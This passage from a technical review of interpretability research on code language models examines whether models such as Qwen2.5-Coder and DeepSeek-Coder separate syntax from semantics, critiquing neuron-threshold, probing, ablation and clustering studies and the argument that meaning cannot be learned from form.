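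A negative result would be hard to interpret in a model trained on ordinary code, because the model may have seen too few examples to learn the rule. The Python checker Pylint warns against reusing these names (*redefined-builtin / W0622*), and code written by GPT-4 models, which this sparse model learned from, probably reuses them rarely. Researchers could instead train a small model from scratch on programs that often reassign built-ins, much as Jin and Rinard did with robot commands, so that correct predictions would depend on tracking what each name refers to. If the model then predicted the results of such programs correctly, researchers could look for the neurons or directions that distinguish one meaning of `len` from another, and remove them to see whether the predictions fail.

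## Does the split hold in larger models and other languages?

CSP-Atlas studied one small, unusually sparse model trained on Python, so its results may not apply to ordinary code models. *What, Where, and How*, Wilam's follow-up from July 2026, used the same extraction method on two dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It covers 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, a compiled language with strict type rules. It adds probes and ablations, but only for Qwen on Python.

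The models come from different companies and were trained on different data. Qwen has 28 layers and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek has 32 layers. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that DeepSeek was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code.

### What changes in a dense model

In a dense model, almost every neuron has some output at every token, so the results depend much more on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. At 0.001 nearly all neurons passed, and at 0.1 the concept fractions were close to zero. Wilam therefore used 0.5 throughout, so the results come from the one setting that produced a clear signal.

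In the sparse model, the consistency filter removed neurons that were active in too few of a concept's 50 prompt variations. It removed none in the dense models, because every neuron that passed the threshold did so on all 50. Wilam takes this as a sign that the neurons are stable concept detectors.

This pattern is odd, though. The prompts vary in their names, layout and surrounding code, so a neuron whose typical output is near 0.5 should pass the threshold on some prompts and fail on others. Wilam doesn't explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that the analysis code averaged the 50 outputs before applying the threshold, which would make every neuron look perfectly consistent whether it was or not. Even if the neurons are consistent, some could be active on all code.

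### The gap depends on the model and the language

These are the average concept fractions, in percent:

| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single statements (6 in each language) | 31.4 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Other keyword constructs (18 in Python, 15 in Rust) | 9.0 | 15.1 | 22.2 | 21.3 |
| Built-ins (34) or Rust "objects" (36) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
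| All concepts | 7.4 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 20.1 |

(The text of the study gives 6.8% for DeepSeek's Python built-ins, but only the 6.0% in its table fits the overall average.)

Qwen's Python results resemble those from the sparse model. Single statements such as `import` and `break` score 13 times as high as built-ins, while loops, functions and similar constructs score much closer to built-ins. In DeepSeek, single statements score only 2.4 times as high as built-ins, and the other constructs score 0.7 points higher than single statements. Because that gap is small, it is better evidence that single statements have no advantage in DeepSeek than that the other constructs have one. Built-ins score lowest in both models.

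In Rust, the three groups have nearly even scores. The objects seem to be mainly standard library types and traits, such as `Vec` and `Debug`, and they score about two-thirds as high as the single statements. The large gap between statements and library names appears in Python, where its size depends on the model, so it isn't a general feature of code models.

The Rust result counts against the suspicion that the method scores library names near zero whatever the model represents, since it gives Rust's library names a high score. But using a Rust library name often requires particular syntax. To use the trait `Drop`, for example, a programmer usually writes a block such as `impl Drop for File { ... }`, while a checker prompt might only mention `Drop` in a comment. A neuron that responds to `impl` blocks could then count as a concept-only neuron for `Drop`. Python's `int`, by contrast, doesn't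 require any particular construct. The levelling out could therefore mean that Rust's library names are easier to recognise from the syntax around them. This is close to Wilam's own explanation, that Rust's stricter syntax makes every concept more distinctive.

In both models, library names account for about four-fifths of the difference between Rust and Python in the overall averages for dedicated circuitry. Wilam's summary that Rust constructs receive two to three times as much dedicated circuitry as their Python equivalents is therefore misleading. For single statements, Qwen's average is slightly lower in Rust than in Python.

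Some constructs show large increases, such as 7.2 times for `return` and 5.1 times for `for`. Wilam notes that the constructs weakest in Python increase the most, and attributes this to Rust's less ambiguous keywords. But dividing by a small Python score tends to give a large ratio, so the same pattern would appear even if the Rust and Python scores were unrelated. The keyword `for` is also hardly less ambiguous in Rust, where it appears in `impl Drop for File` as well as in loops. That line would be a useful checker prompt because it uses `for` in working code without a loop.

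In Qwen, the six Python statements share a distinctive pattern across layers, with an early burst of active neurons and a later rise. In Rust, only `use` and `super` have this pattern, and both belong to the module system. Rust's `break` and `continue` lack the pattern even though they also have no nested body, which counts against the idea that models treat single statements alike because they have no body.

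### Do the models agree on which concepts get dedicated neurons?

Wilam ranked the concepts by concept fraction in each model and compared the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. With nearly 60 concepts per language, correlations this high are very unlikely to arise by chance.

Part of the Python correlation must come from the built-ins, which make up more than half of the concepts and tend to score low in both models. This effect is smaller in Rust, where the groups have similar average scores, so the Rust correlation is better evidence that individual concepts score similarly in both models.

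Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get dedicated neurons. But the two models could also agree because they were given the same programs and checkers. If one concept's programs differ more from its checkers than another's do, that concept will probably score higher in both models, regardless of what they represent about grammar.

An untrained network would be a good control here too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. If two untrained networks also produced similar concept rankings, the correlation would mostly reflect the prompts.

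### Neurons shared between Python and Rust

Wilam also compared neurons across the two languages for seven pairs of equivalent constructs. The sharing score is the number of concept-only neurons common to both constructs in a pair, divided by the size of the smaller set and averaged over layers.

| Pair | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
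| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |

The pairs rank in the same order in both models except for loop control, but DeepSeek's average score is almost twice Qwen's. Wilam counts a pair as shared if it scores above 10%, so all seven pairs count as shared in DeepSeek and six do in Qwen.

The 10% cut-off may be no higher than chance. If two sets are unrelated, the expected score is the size of the larger set divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Qwen's layers each output 3,584 numbers, and its concept-only set for Python's `break` has 362 neurons in layer 19, so about 10% of an unrelated smaller set would overlap with it by chance. Scores around 50% are more convincing, but they also need a comparison with mismatched pairs, such as a Python loop and a Rust import. If those overlap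 just as much, the shared neurons may respond to code in general.

Other studies provide better evidence that models reuse neurons across languages, but they don't show that models reuse them for particular constructs. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* looked for neurons specific to each of 11 programming languages in two Llama-based models. Such neurons were hard to find for C# and Java, which closely resemble several of the other languages. In a preliminary test, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* switched off about 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons, chosen because they were not specific to any one language. The model's success rate on coding problems fell from 35–49% to zero in all five languages tested. A drop that large may mean that the model could no longer write coherent text of any kind.

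### The gap of 10 to 13 layers

The models differ much more in where their concept fractions peak. In Qwen the peak is around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In DeepSeek it is at layers 6 to 7 for both languages, about a fifth of the way through. Wilam reports a gap of 12 to 13 layers in both languages, though the layer numbers imply 10 to 11 for Rust. Wilam concludes that each model has its own location for processing code constructs.

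Comparing layers by a fixed threshold is risky because the typical size of activations changes with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the norm of a transformer's hidden states often grows by several orders of magnitude between the first and last layers. Scale also varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. These figures are for hidden states, whereas Wilam measured what each feed-forward layer adds to them, which is part of what makes them grow.

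Suppose a neuron's output is 0.55 on loops and 0.45 on checkers. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts as concept-only. If a neuron in another layer has the same pattern at three times the scale, its outputs are 1.65 and 1.35, so it counts as shared. At a third of the scale, it isn't in the circuit. A peak in the concept fraction could therefore mark the layer where many outputs happen to be close to 0.5.

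Both models show signs of this problem. In Qwen's late layers, the circuits include nearly every neuron, and nearly every neuron also responds to the checkers, so the concept fraction has to be low. In DeepSeek, the circuits for the six Python single statements are almost empty until layers 10 to 12, yet the average concept fraction peaks at layers 6 to 7. If other concepts also have tiny circuits in layers 6 and 7, the peak depends on only a few neurons. For example, a circuit with three neurons has a concept fraction of 33% if one of them is concept-only.

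The gap may still be real. A simple check would be to set each layer's threshold so that the same share of neurons is active in every layer, and see whether the peaks stay where they are.

### Switching off the concept neurons

To test whether Qwen uses the neurons, Wilam set a construct's concept-only neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The score is the change in a target token's log-probability on programs with the construct, minus the change on checker prompts. A negative score means that the log-probability falls more on programs with the construct. The last column gives the score when the same number of random neurons are set to zero instead.

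| Construct | Neurons removed | Layer | Concept-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| Try | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| While | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| Assert | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| FunctionDef | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| For | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| Break | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear passes, FunctionDef and For as marginal, and Break as a failure because random neurons had a larger effect. Constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons showed no measurable effect.

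These effects are small. A score of −0.054 means a target probability of 60% would fall to about 57% if the checkers were unaffected. Removing several hundred random neurons also shifted the score by 0.04 to 0.07 in either direction, as much as any concept-only set did. The study doesn't report how much the random result varies between draws, so the passes for Try and While could be luck. Import is the most convincing case, because its 72 neurons had a fairly large effect and random sets of similar size had almost none.

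The table also shows each construct only at the layer where its ablation had the greatest effect. With 28 layers to choose from, a large negative score is likely to appear by chance. A fairer comparison would also show the random neurons at the layer where ablating them had the greatest effect.

Wilam's experiment tests only one direction, although Wilam calls the result a double dissociation. Testing the other direction would mean removing neurons that respond to the bare word and showing that this impairs the checkers more. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested both directions for a different pair of functions, detecting toxic text and choosing the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features found only in the detection circuit cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the predicted token. Removing features found only in the prediction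 circuit changed the token every time and lowered the toxicity score by less than 1.

All seven constructs in the ablations are syntactic. Wilam didn't remove neurons for built-ins or test whether removing the neurons for a statement affects how Qwen handles types, so the results can't show that Qwen separates syntax from semantics.

### Probes that succeed in every layer

For the 24 Python constructs with keywords, Wilam also trained linear probes to distinguish programs containing a construct from that construct's checker prompts. In Qwen, accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% in every layer. Wilam concludes that the model has a decodable representation of the constructs from the earliest layers, even where few neurons pass the threshold.

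The high accuracy in the first layers is a reason for caution, because a transformer needs some layers to combine tokens into larger structures, and probes for syntax trees did best several layers in. The checkers put keywords in places such as comments and strings, so they probably contain many more comment signs and quotation marks than programs with the real construct. A probe could use these differences to tell the two sets of prompts apart without detecting the construct.

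Work on natural language shows how far such cues can take a probe:

- *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a text involved ambition. It reached 87% using only the average of Llama-3-8B's input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text.
- Li and Subramani found that probes could identify a word's base form with 80–100% accuracy in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. They attribute most of the early accuracy to surface correlations.

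Wilam reports no selectivity and no comparison with a probe trained only on the words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) makes such a comparison for one of its tasks, requiring the probe on hidden states to beat a classifier trained on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. If word counts alone scored above 90% on Wilam's prompts, no probe could pass that test, and the prompts would need to be harder.

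It would also be useful to probe the built-ins, which might be just as easy to decode despite their low concept fractions.

### A cluster of Rust types and traits

At layer 14 of Qwen, nine Rust concepts share many of their concept-only neurons: Enum, Send, Option, Iterator, Copy, Eq, Drop, Debug and ToString. Most are traits, which describe what a Rust type can do. For example, a type with `Copy` can be duplicated by copying its bits, and a type with `Eq` can be compared for equality. The nine belong to different syntactic categories, so Wilam argues that Qwen groups them by their role in Rust's type system. If so, the overlap would be evidence that neurons are organised by meaning.

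The average Jaccard similarity between the nine sets is 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of nine concepts. Fewer than one in 1,000 random groups scored as high. Groups for memory and for data definition were slightly more similar than chance (0.190 and 0.199), but a control-flow group was not (0.129).

The problem is that the groups were suggested by clustering the same neuron sets. Even if every concept had a random set of neurons, some group of nine concepts would overlap more than the rest. Clustering would tend to find that group, which would then easily beat groups not selected for overlap. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that ordinary tests produce far too many false positives when the groups come from clustering. In simulations from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), an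 ordinary test found a difference between clusters in 85% to 100% of cases where none existed. Those tests compare averages rather than shared neurons, but the selection problem is the same.

It isn't clear how closely Wilam followed the clustering. The members of the control-flow group are barely more similar to each other than chance, so Wilam probably didn't choose them for their overlap alone. But the type-and-trait group doesn't follow meaning very well. It includes `Debug`, while `Display`, a very similar trait for printing values, is in the data-definition group, along with the traits `Default`, `Hash` and `Read` and even the keyword `trait`. This would make sense if Wilam chose the members by overlap and added the label afterwards.

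The overlap may well be more than chance, since 0.535 is nearly five times the random average. But similar prompt templates could explain it, as they could for the single statements in CSP-Atlas.

Wilam didn't detect the cluster in DeepSeek at layer 14. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek lacks it, because Wilam also argues that a given layer number doesn't mean the same thing in both models. A better test would define the groups in advance, such as all the traits in Rust's documentation, and then check every layer of both models. To account for searching many layers, it should compare the best layer for that group with the best layer for each random group.

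## Are syntax and semantics kept in different layers or directions?

Studies so far don't settle whether code models work out syntax in early layers and semantics in later ones, as language models are commonly thought to do with grammar and meaning. AST-Probe usually recovered syntax trees best at layers 4 or 5 of 12, and probes for types did best near the middle of two decoders, but these were different models. The layers where Wilam's constructs stood out most also differed by 10 to 13 layers between Qwen and DeepSeek. Testing whether syntax and semantics are separated by layer requires measuring both in every layer of the same model.

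### Words below, topics above

In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) reached an early version of this conclusion for two 32-layer models, CodeGen and PolyCoder. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they collected the 50 pieces of code that activated it most. They then read the collections for about 15 to 25 neurons per layer for each library or function they studied.

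Researchers found neurons in CodeGen's lower layers that respond to a single word, such as `frame` in layer 1 and `assert` in layer 7. In higher layers, they found neurons for mathematics (layer 14), images (layer 26) and the loss functions used to train neural networks (layer 32). They concluded that lower layers capture syntax and higher layers capture semantics.

Their examples suggest "words early, topics late" more than "syntax early, semantics late", though a few hand-picked neurons can't establish a trend in either direction. The `frame` and `assert` neurons detect words rather than syntactic constructs. `frame` isn't a Python keyword, and the code that activates the `assert` neuron consists of method calls such as `self.assertEqual`, not assert statements. The higher neurons detect topics, which are a kind of meaning but have little to do with types or what a program does. The published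 neuron closest to detecting a syntactic construct responds to both `for` and `while` loops in Java, and it is in layer 31 of PolyCoder.

### The concept layers of Llama and Qwen

Yin, Gu and Shen tested the picture more systematically in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64, on programming problems with solutions in five languages. In each layer they measured:

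- how accurately a linear probe could name a token's AST node type from its hidden state
- how similar a function's vector was to that of the same function with its variables renamed
- how similar it was to that of a solution to the same problem in another language.

Both similarity measures use the cosine of the angle between two programs' averaged token vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

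| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the AST probe does worst | about 9 | about 36 |
| Layers where equivalent programs are most alike | 8–15 | 31–43 |

In both models, the probe was most accurate in the earliest layers, then became less accurate before improving again towards the end. Yin and colleagues call the layers with high similarity and low probe accuracy "concept layers". They argue that early layers parse the code, concept layers hold its logic independently of language, and late layers rebuild the syntax needed for output.

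It is hard to judge how much syntax the concept layers lose, because the paper shows the probe's accuracies only as a curve, without exact values or a baseline for guessing. It describes fine-grained syntax in these layers as "no longer linearly recoverable", but accuracy could still be high at the curve's lowest point. The same U-shape could reflect a fall from 95% to 85%, which would leave most of the syntax recoverable, or a fall to 40%, which would be a substantial loss.

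The curve may also reflect the tokens themselves more than syntax. A token's node type can often be inferred from the token alone, and the token is easiest to read from the first layers. As with Wilam's probes, success this early probably doesn't come from parsing, which takes several layers. The late recovery could have a similar explanation, since the last layers encode the next token, which is often part of the same construct as the current one.

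A selectivity score for each layer would help here. Probing only tokens whose role varies, such as `for` in loops and in list comprehensions, would also help.

### Similar compared with what?

A more basic problem with the similarity scores is that Yin and colleagues averaged them over matched pairs only and describe no comparison with unrelated programs. Cosine similarity can be high for any two programs if the vectors in a layer share a large component.

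For example, suppose every program's vector in some layer is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts of unrelated programs are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The cosine for two unrelated programs is then

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9$$

In a layer where the shared part has length 1, the same two programs would score 0.5. A band of high similarity could therefore mark the layers where the shared part is largest, regardless of what they encode about the programs. This concern is realistic because Li and Subramani found extremely large values in the middle layers of a smaller Qwen model.

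Yin and colleagues report that the early layers also combine fairly high similarity with high probe accuracy, which is another reason for doubt. If those layers mainly process surface syntax, the similarity between Python and Java solutions there shouldn't come from their logic. Acevedo and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on English, where their neighbour-ranking score was 0 in every layer for randomly paired sentences.

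Yin and colleagues' clone-detection test is better evidence, because it includes pairs that don't match. The task is to decide whether two programs do the same thing despite looking different. They labelled a pair as clones if its cosine similarity was above a threshold they had chosen on separate data. The best F1 was 0.82 for Llama, at layer 9, and about 0.86 for Qwen, at layer 38, both within the concept layers. Asking the models directly whether the two programs were equivalent gave an F1 of 0.68 for Llama and 0.77 for Qwen.

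A shared component can't produce this result, since it would raise the similarity of clones and non-clones alike. So the middle layers carry information that helps identify programs with the same purpose. But the programs come from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contests. Solutions to one problem tend to share constants, output strings such as "Yes" and "No", and ways of reading the input, so some of the success may come from shared words. Comparing the result with that of a classifier based only on word overlap would show how much.

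### A stricter score on the same model

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-8B, in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, and their score does compare each matched pair with unrelated programs. They used 581 programs, each written in seven languages. For two languages, let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between program $i$ in the first and program $j$ in the second. The alignment score is the share of programs for which

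$$c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\,\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}$$

A Java program counts as aligned with its Python version only if the two are more similar to each other than either is to any of the other 580 programs in the opposite language. Random similarities would give a score below 0.1%, and a component shared by all the programs wouldn't raise the score.

Alignment dips at layer 2, then rises through almost the whole network, reaching about 0.9 on average just before the final layer. By this measure, the middle layers (8 to 15) do not stand out, because alignment also rises before and after them.

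The two results are compatible, because the average similarity of matched pairs can fall while those pairs become easier to tell from mismatched ones. But together the results undermine the claim that Llama has a band of layers where it represents meaning best. The exact curve also depends on the data. In Kargaran and colleagues' programs, the versions in different languages use the same variable names, so the model could match many of them by name. Renaming the variables in one language before recomputing the alignment score would remove this cue.

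A layer that aligns a Java program closely with its Python version can still retain surface information, including which language each is written in. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify the programming language of a piece of code almost perfectly in nearly every layer of three models.

Kargaran and colleagues also found a more direct sign of shared meaning. They applied the model's output step to hidden states from intermediate layers to see which tokens those states resembled. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, where `..` marks a range of numbers, tokens such as `range`, `interval` and `until` ranked highly in intermediate layers. None of these is a keyword in Java or Rust. The model seems to have represented the idea of a range before producing the Rust symbol for it. But this is a single example,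 and the words also occur together in text about loops, so word association could explain the result.

### Neurons for single languages

If middle layers hold a program's logic and other parts of the network hold its form, damaging the parts specific to one language should leave the model able to handle other languages. To find such parts, Yin and colleagues scored each neuron for each language by averaging the product of its absolute activation and absolute gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the neuron would affect the model's predictions. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score there was among the highest overall and at least 1.5 times its score in any other language.

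They then set these neurons to zero and had the model write programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in up to three attempts:

| Neurons removed | Llama: Python | Llama: Go | Qwen: Python | Qwen: Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 35 | 77 | 71 |
| Python-specific | 8 | 27 | 44 | 68 |
| The same number, at random | 38 | 31 | 55 | 52 |
| Go-specific | 45 | 4 | 71 | 4 |
| The same number, at random | 48 | 33 | 67 | 58 |

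This is a causal double dissociation between Python and Go. The Go result in Llama is especially clear, because removing only 315 neurons almost eliminated working Go programs and barely affected Python. Llama's Python neurons are less specific. Removing them also reduced its JavaScript score from 41% to 9%, far more than removing random neurons did. This didn't happen in Qwen.

The experiment separates languages rather than syntax and semantics. A program fails its tests whether the model gets one common token wrong, such as Go's `:=`, or loses information about what a library function does. Sorting the failed programs into those that don't compile and those that compile but give wrong output would show which kind of information the neurons encode.

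Language-specific neurons also don't follow a simple order from form to meaning. Using a different method, Kargaran and colleagues found most of them in the lowest layers and a second group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to one language were mostly in the top layers, 29 to 31, which supports Yin and colleagues' view that the last layers again represent details of the output language.

### Clusters that mix spelling, grammar and meaning

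Clustering can also show what a layer emphasises. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) divided the token vectors of CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite into 350 clusters each. Some clusters in the final layers contain similarly spelled names, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. Others contain words with the same grammatical role, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`, or related functions, such as `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`.

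| | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters where at least 90% of tokens have the same syntactic label | 94% | 27% | 78% |
| Syntactic labels that have such a cluster | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| Clusters that mostly share a prefix | 33% | 11% | 26% |

(The figures are for layer 12, except that DeepSeek's syntactic figures are for layer 27.)

The 94% figure overstates how far grammar organises CodeBERT's last layer. Variable names all have nearly the same syntactic label, so a cluster of names that end in "1" would count as syntactic. There are probably many such clusters, because Sharma and colleagues removed the most frequent tokens, including `int` and `{`, so names make up a larger share of the tokens that remain. UniXcoder's 96 syntactic clusters cover only five labels. Some randomly chosen groups of tokens would also count as syntactic, so they would be a useful baseline.

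Syntactic agreement was highest in the early and middle layers and then levelled off or declined, most sharply in UniXcoder, which fits the common picture. But spelling still shapes about a third of the clusters in CodeBERT's last layer, and the members of a single cluster can share a prefix, a grammatical role and a topic, so the clusters don't divide into one set for syntax and another for semantics.

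Sharma and colleagues also edited the code and measured how much the clusters changed. They paired each old cluster with a new one and calculated the pairs' Jaccard similarity, then subtracted the average from 1, so a lower score means more stable clusters:

| Edit | Instability |
|---|---|
| Negate Boolean expressions | 0.23 |
| Rename identifiers | 0.32 |
| Insert statements that do nothing | 0.42 |
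| Shuffle the order of statements | 0.47 |

Two clusters of 100 tokens that share 81 would score 0.32. The headline average of 0.288 includes three comparisons with fine-tuned models, two of which show exactly zero change. The average for the 11 code edits is 0.312. One of those edits, replacing identifiers with standard names, also scores exactly zero, which is surprising because other kinds of renaming score about 0.33.

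The figures only weakly support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the clusters are grounded in meaning and robust to superficial changes. Inserting a statement that does nothing disturbs the clusters more than most other edits do, even though the program's behaviour stays the same. The highest score comes from shuffling statements, which often changes what a program does, so that edit may not have preserved meaning. Some of the instability may also come from the clustering algorithm, which can produce different groups from different random starting points. Clustering the unedited code twice would show how much.

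### Directions in code

Comparing layers can't show whether a layer that holds both syntax and semantics keeps them in different directions.

Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) come closest to testing this on code in *GeoMathCode*. They had Qwen3.5-9B solve geometry problems and write Python to draw the diagrams. They then parsed the code and took the hidden states for three categories, which they call control flow (such as loops), function calls and data flow (such as assignments).

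In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, the categories formed partly separate regions. The states for `for` loops overlapped with those for data flow and function calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they overlap because a loop does several things at once. It repeats a block, assigns a new value to its variable each time, and often calls a function such as `range`.

The categories don't test whether form and behaviour are mixed. An assignment is a type of statement, so "data flow" here, unlike the links between statements that Ma and colleagues probed for, is as syntactic as "control flow". The map also comes from t-SNE, which keeps nearby points together but distorts larger distances, so categories that overlap in two dimensions may not overlap in the full space.

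Their comparison of two classifiers is more informative. One was linear, and the other gave each hidden state the most common label among its nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour classifier got worse at telling individual functions apart in deeper layers, while the linear one stayed more accurate. The deeper layers apparently place functions with similar jobs, such as the plotting functions, close together but keep a direction that identifies each one. But plotting functions also appear in the same kinds of script, so the grouping could come from shared context rather than from what the functions do.

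### Directions in English, and how to test them in code

The two studies of English described earlier go much further, because they fitted one component for grammar and another for meaning and tested each against the other.

Saha and colleagues learned a matrix $Q$ that rewrites a hidden state $h$ in three parts:

$$Qh = [\,z_{\text{syntax}},\; z_{\text{meaning}},\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

Training adjusts $Q$ so that sentences with the same grammatical template are close together in the first part and paraphrases are close together in the second. The neuron sorting and rotation described earlier are restricted forms of $Q$. Allowing $Q$ to stretch the space as well as rotate it raised the grammar score from 0.85 to 0.94 but left the meaning score at about 0.66. $Q$ was trained on one collection of sentences and tested on another, so these scores don't just reflect memorised pairs.

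Saha and colleagues found this separation at every depth of the models they examined. A model can therefore keep grammar and meaning apart within a single layer, without finishing one before starting the other. However, they measured only which sentences were neighbours, and didn't test how removing either part would change the language model's predictions.

Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, the grammar directions accounted for more of a sentence vector's squared length in the early layers, and the meaning directions for more in the central ones. Together they accounted for at most about 40%, so most of each vector encodes either something else or grammar and meaning in a form that simple averages miss. The main results also held in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, although in Gemma the meaning signal peaked earlier and then dipped.

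The controls show that the directions are specific to particular templates and sentence meanings. Removing the wrong template's direction left a probe able to name the template with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.10 after removing the right one. Removing an unrelated sentence's meaning direction left the rate of finding the paraphrase at 0.83, compared with 0.66 after removing the sentence's own.

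Nobody appears to have published either test on code, although code is in some ways better suited to them. For `total_length`, this function would serve as a partner with the same syntax:

```python
def scale_up(rows):
    k = 1
    for r in rows:
        k *= max(r)
    return k
```

A multi-line function that adds up the lengths of words could be paired with one that has the same statements, nested in the same way, but computes something else. It could also be paired with the one-line version, `return sum(len(w) for w in words)`, which has the same meaning. Researchers can test whether two programs have the same meaning by running them on many inputs and comparing the results, whereas they have to rely on judgment to decide whether two English sentences are paraphrases. Versions of the function in Java, Go and Rust could replace Acevedo and colleagues' translations.

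The hard part would be controlling for shared words. English sentences with the same template can have almost no words in common, but two Python functions with the same syntax tree will usually share `def`, `for`, `in`, `return` and most of their punctuation. Averaging the vectors of many such functions might therefore give a direction for those tokens rather than for the tree. One control would be to shuffle each function's tokens, average the new vectors, and remove that direction instead. If removing it did as much damage as removing the original, the "syntax" direction would mostly encode which tokens are present. Functions with the same meaning would also need new variable names, so that they couldn't be matched by shared names.

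Researchers could then remove each direction while the model continues a program and check whether the model makes indentation errors, type errors, or both.

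## Do the models rely on surface statistics instead?

There are two common arguments that code models rely on surface statistics rather than on what programs mean. The first is that, in principle, a system can't learn meaning from text alone. The second is the empirical claim that code models depend on familiar names and patterns and fail when these change. The second could be right even if the first is wrong.

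### Can text alone teach a model what code does?

Bender and Koller (2020) claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model can't, even in principle, learn meaning from form alone. They define form as anything observable in a language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. For a Java program, that something is a function from inputs to outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They argue that the model can't learn to do this, however much code it is trained on, because the code contains no information about how to execute it.

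This argument applies mainly to runtime semantics. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn syntax from text, and perhaps also what they call "deep syntax", such as graphs of how the words in a sentence depend on one another. By the same reasoning, a model could also learn much of a program's static semantics, such as which assignment a variable refers to.

The usual reply is that real code contains traces of its own behaviour. For example, a test for the function `total_length` might be:

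```python
assert total_length(["tree", "ox"]) == 6
```

Programmers mostly write tests that they expect to pass, so a model can predict the `6` better if it computes what the function returns. Bender and Koller grant that a system could learn from such tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding, which goes beyond form. It isn't clear why a model that predicts the next token would need special equipment, since the `6` is a token like any other. And if text that includes tests counts as grounded, their argument doesn't apply to models trained on ordinary collections of code.

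The training texts for Jin and Rinard's robot model included traces of this kind as final grids, and those for Wu and colleagues' variable-binding model included them as answers to queries. The models' success shows how much a model can learn from such traces, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined whether tests could be enough to learn meaning. Their ideal learner can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in plain arithmetic, a finite number of queries is enough. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value, so `2+6` and `8` get the same number.

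Variables break this condition, because `x` can be 2 in one program and 3 in another. For languages that don't meet the condition, Merrill and colleagues construct a case that no finite number of questions can settle. Suppose a language has a constant M of unknown value, and its programs check whether some number is less than M. If M is infinite, every check returns True. But after any finite number of checks, M could still be a finite number larger than all those tried.

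This proof rules out a learner that works for every language in the class. It leaves open whether a model can learn how assignment works in Python, or most of a language's behaviour. Some models also learn from whether the programs they write pass tests, which Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover.

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, came closer to the Java thought experiment. They studied models such as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which had learned to fill in missing tokens and had no information about outputs or execution. In one test they swapped the two branches of an `if` statement:

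```java
if (a == b) { return true; }  else { return false; }
if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

Both lines do the same thing. With the operator hidden, the model filled in `==` in the first version and `!=` in the second. Apart from the operator, the two versions contain the same tokens, so token counts can't explain the difference. Across real Java functions, the models usually got both versions right, and renaming the local variables lowered GraphCodeBERT's accuracy by at most about 4%.

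However, both versions follow common local patterns. Plenty of ordinary code returns false right after a `!=`, creates an object after `== null`, or uses one after `!= null`. A model could pass by learning these patterns separately, without representing that the two programs are equivalent. The experiment rules out the crudest surface statistics but not more detailed ones.

### Taking the names away

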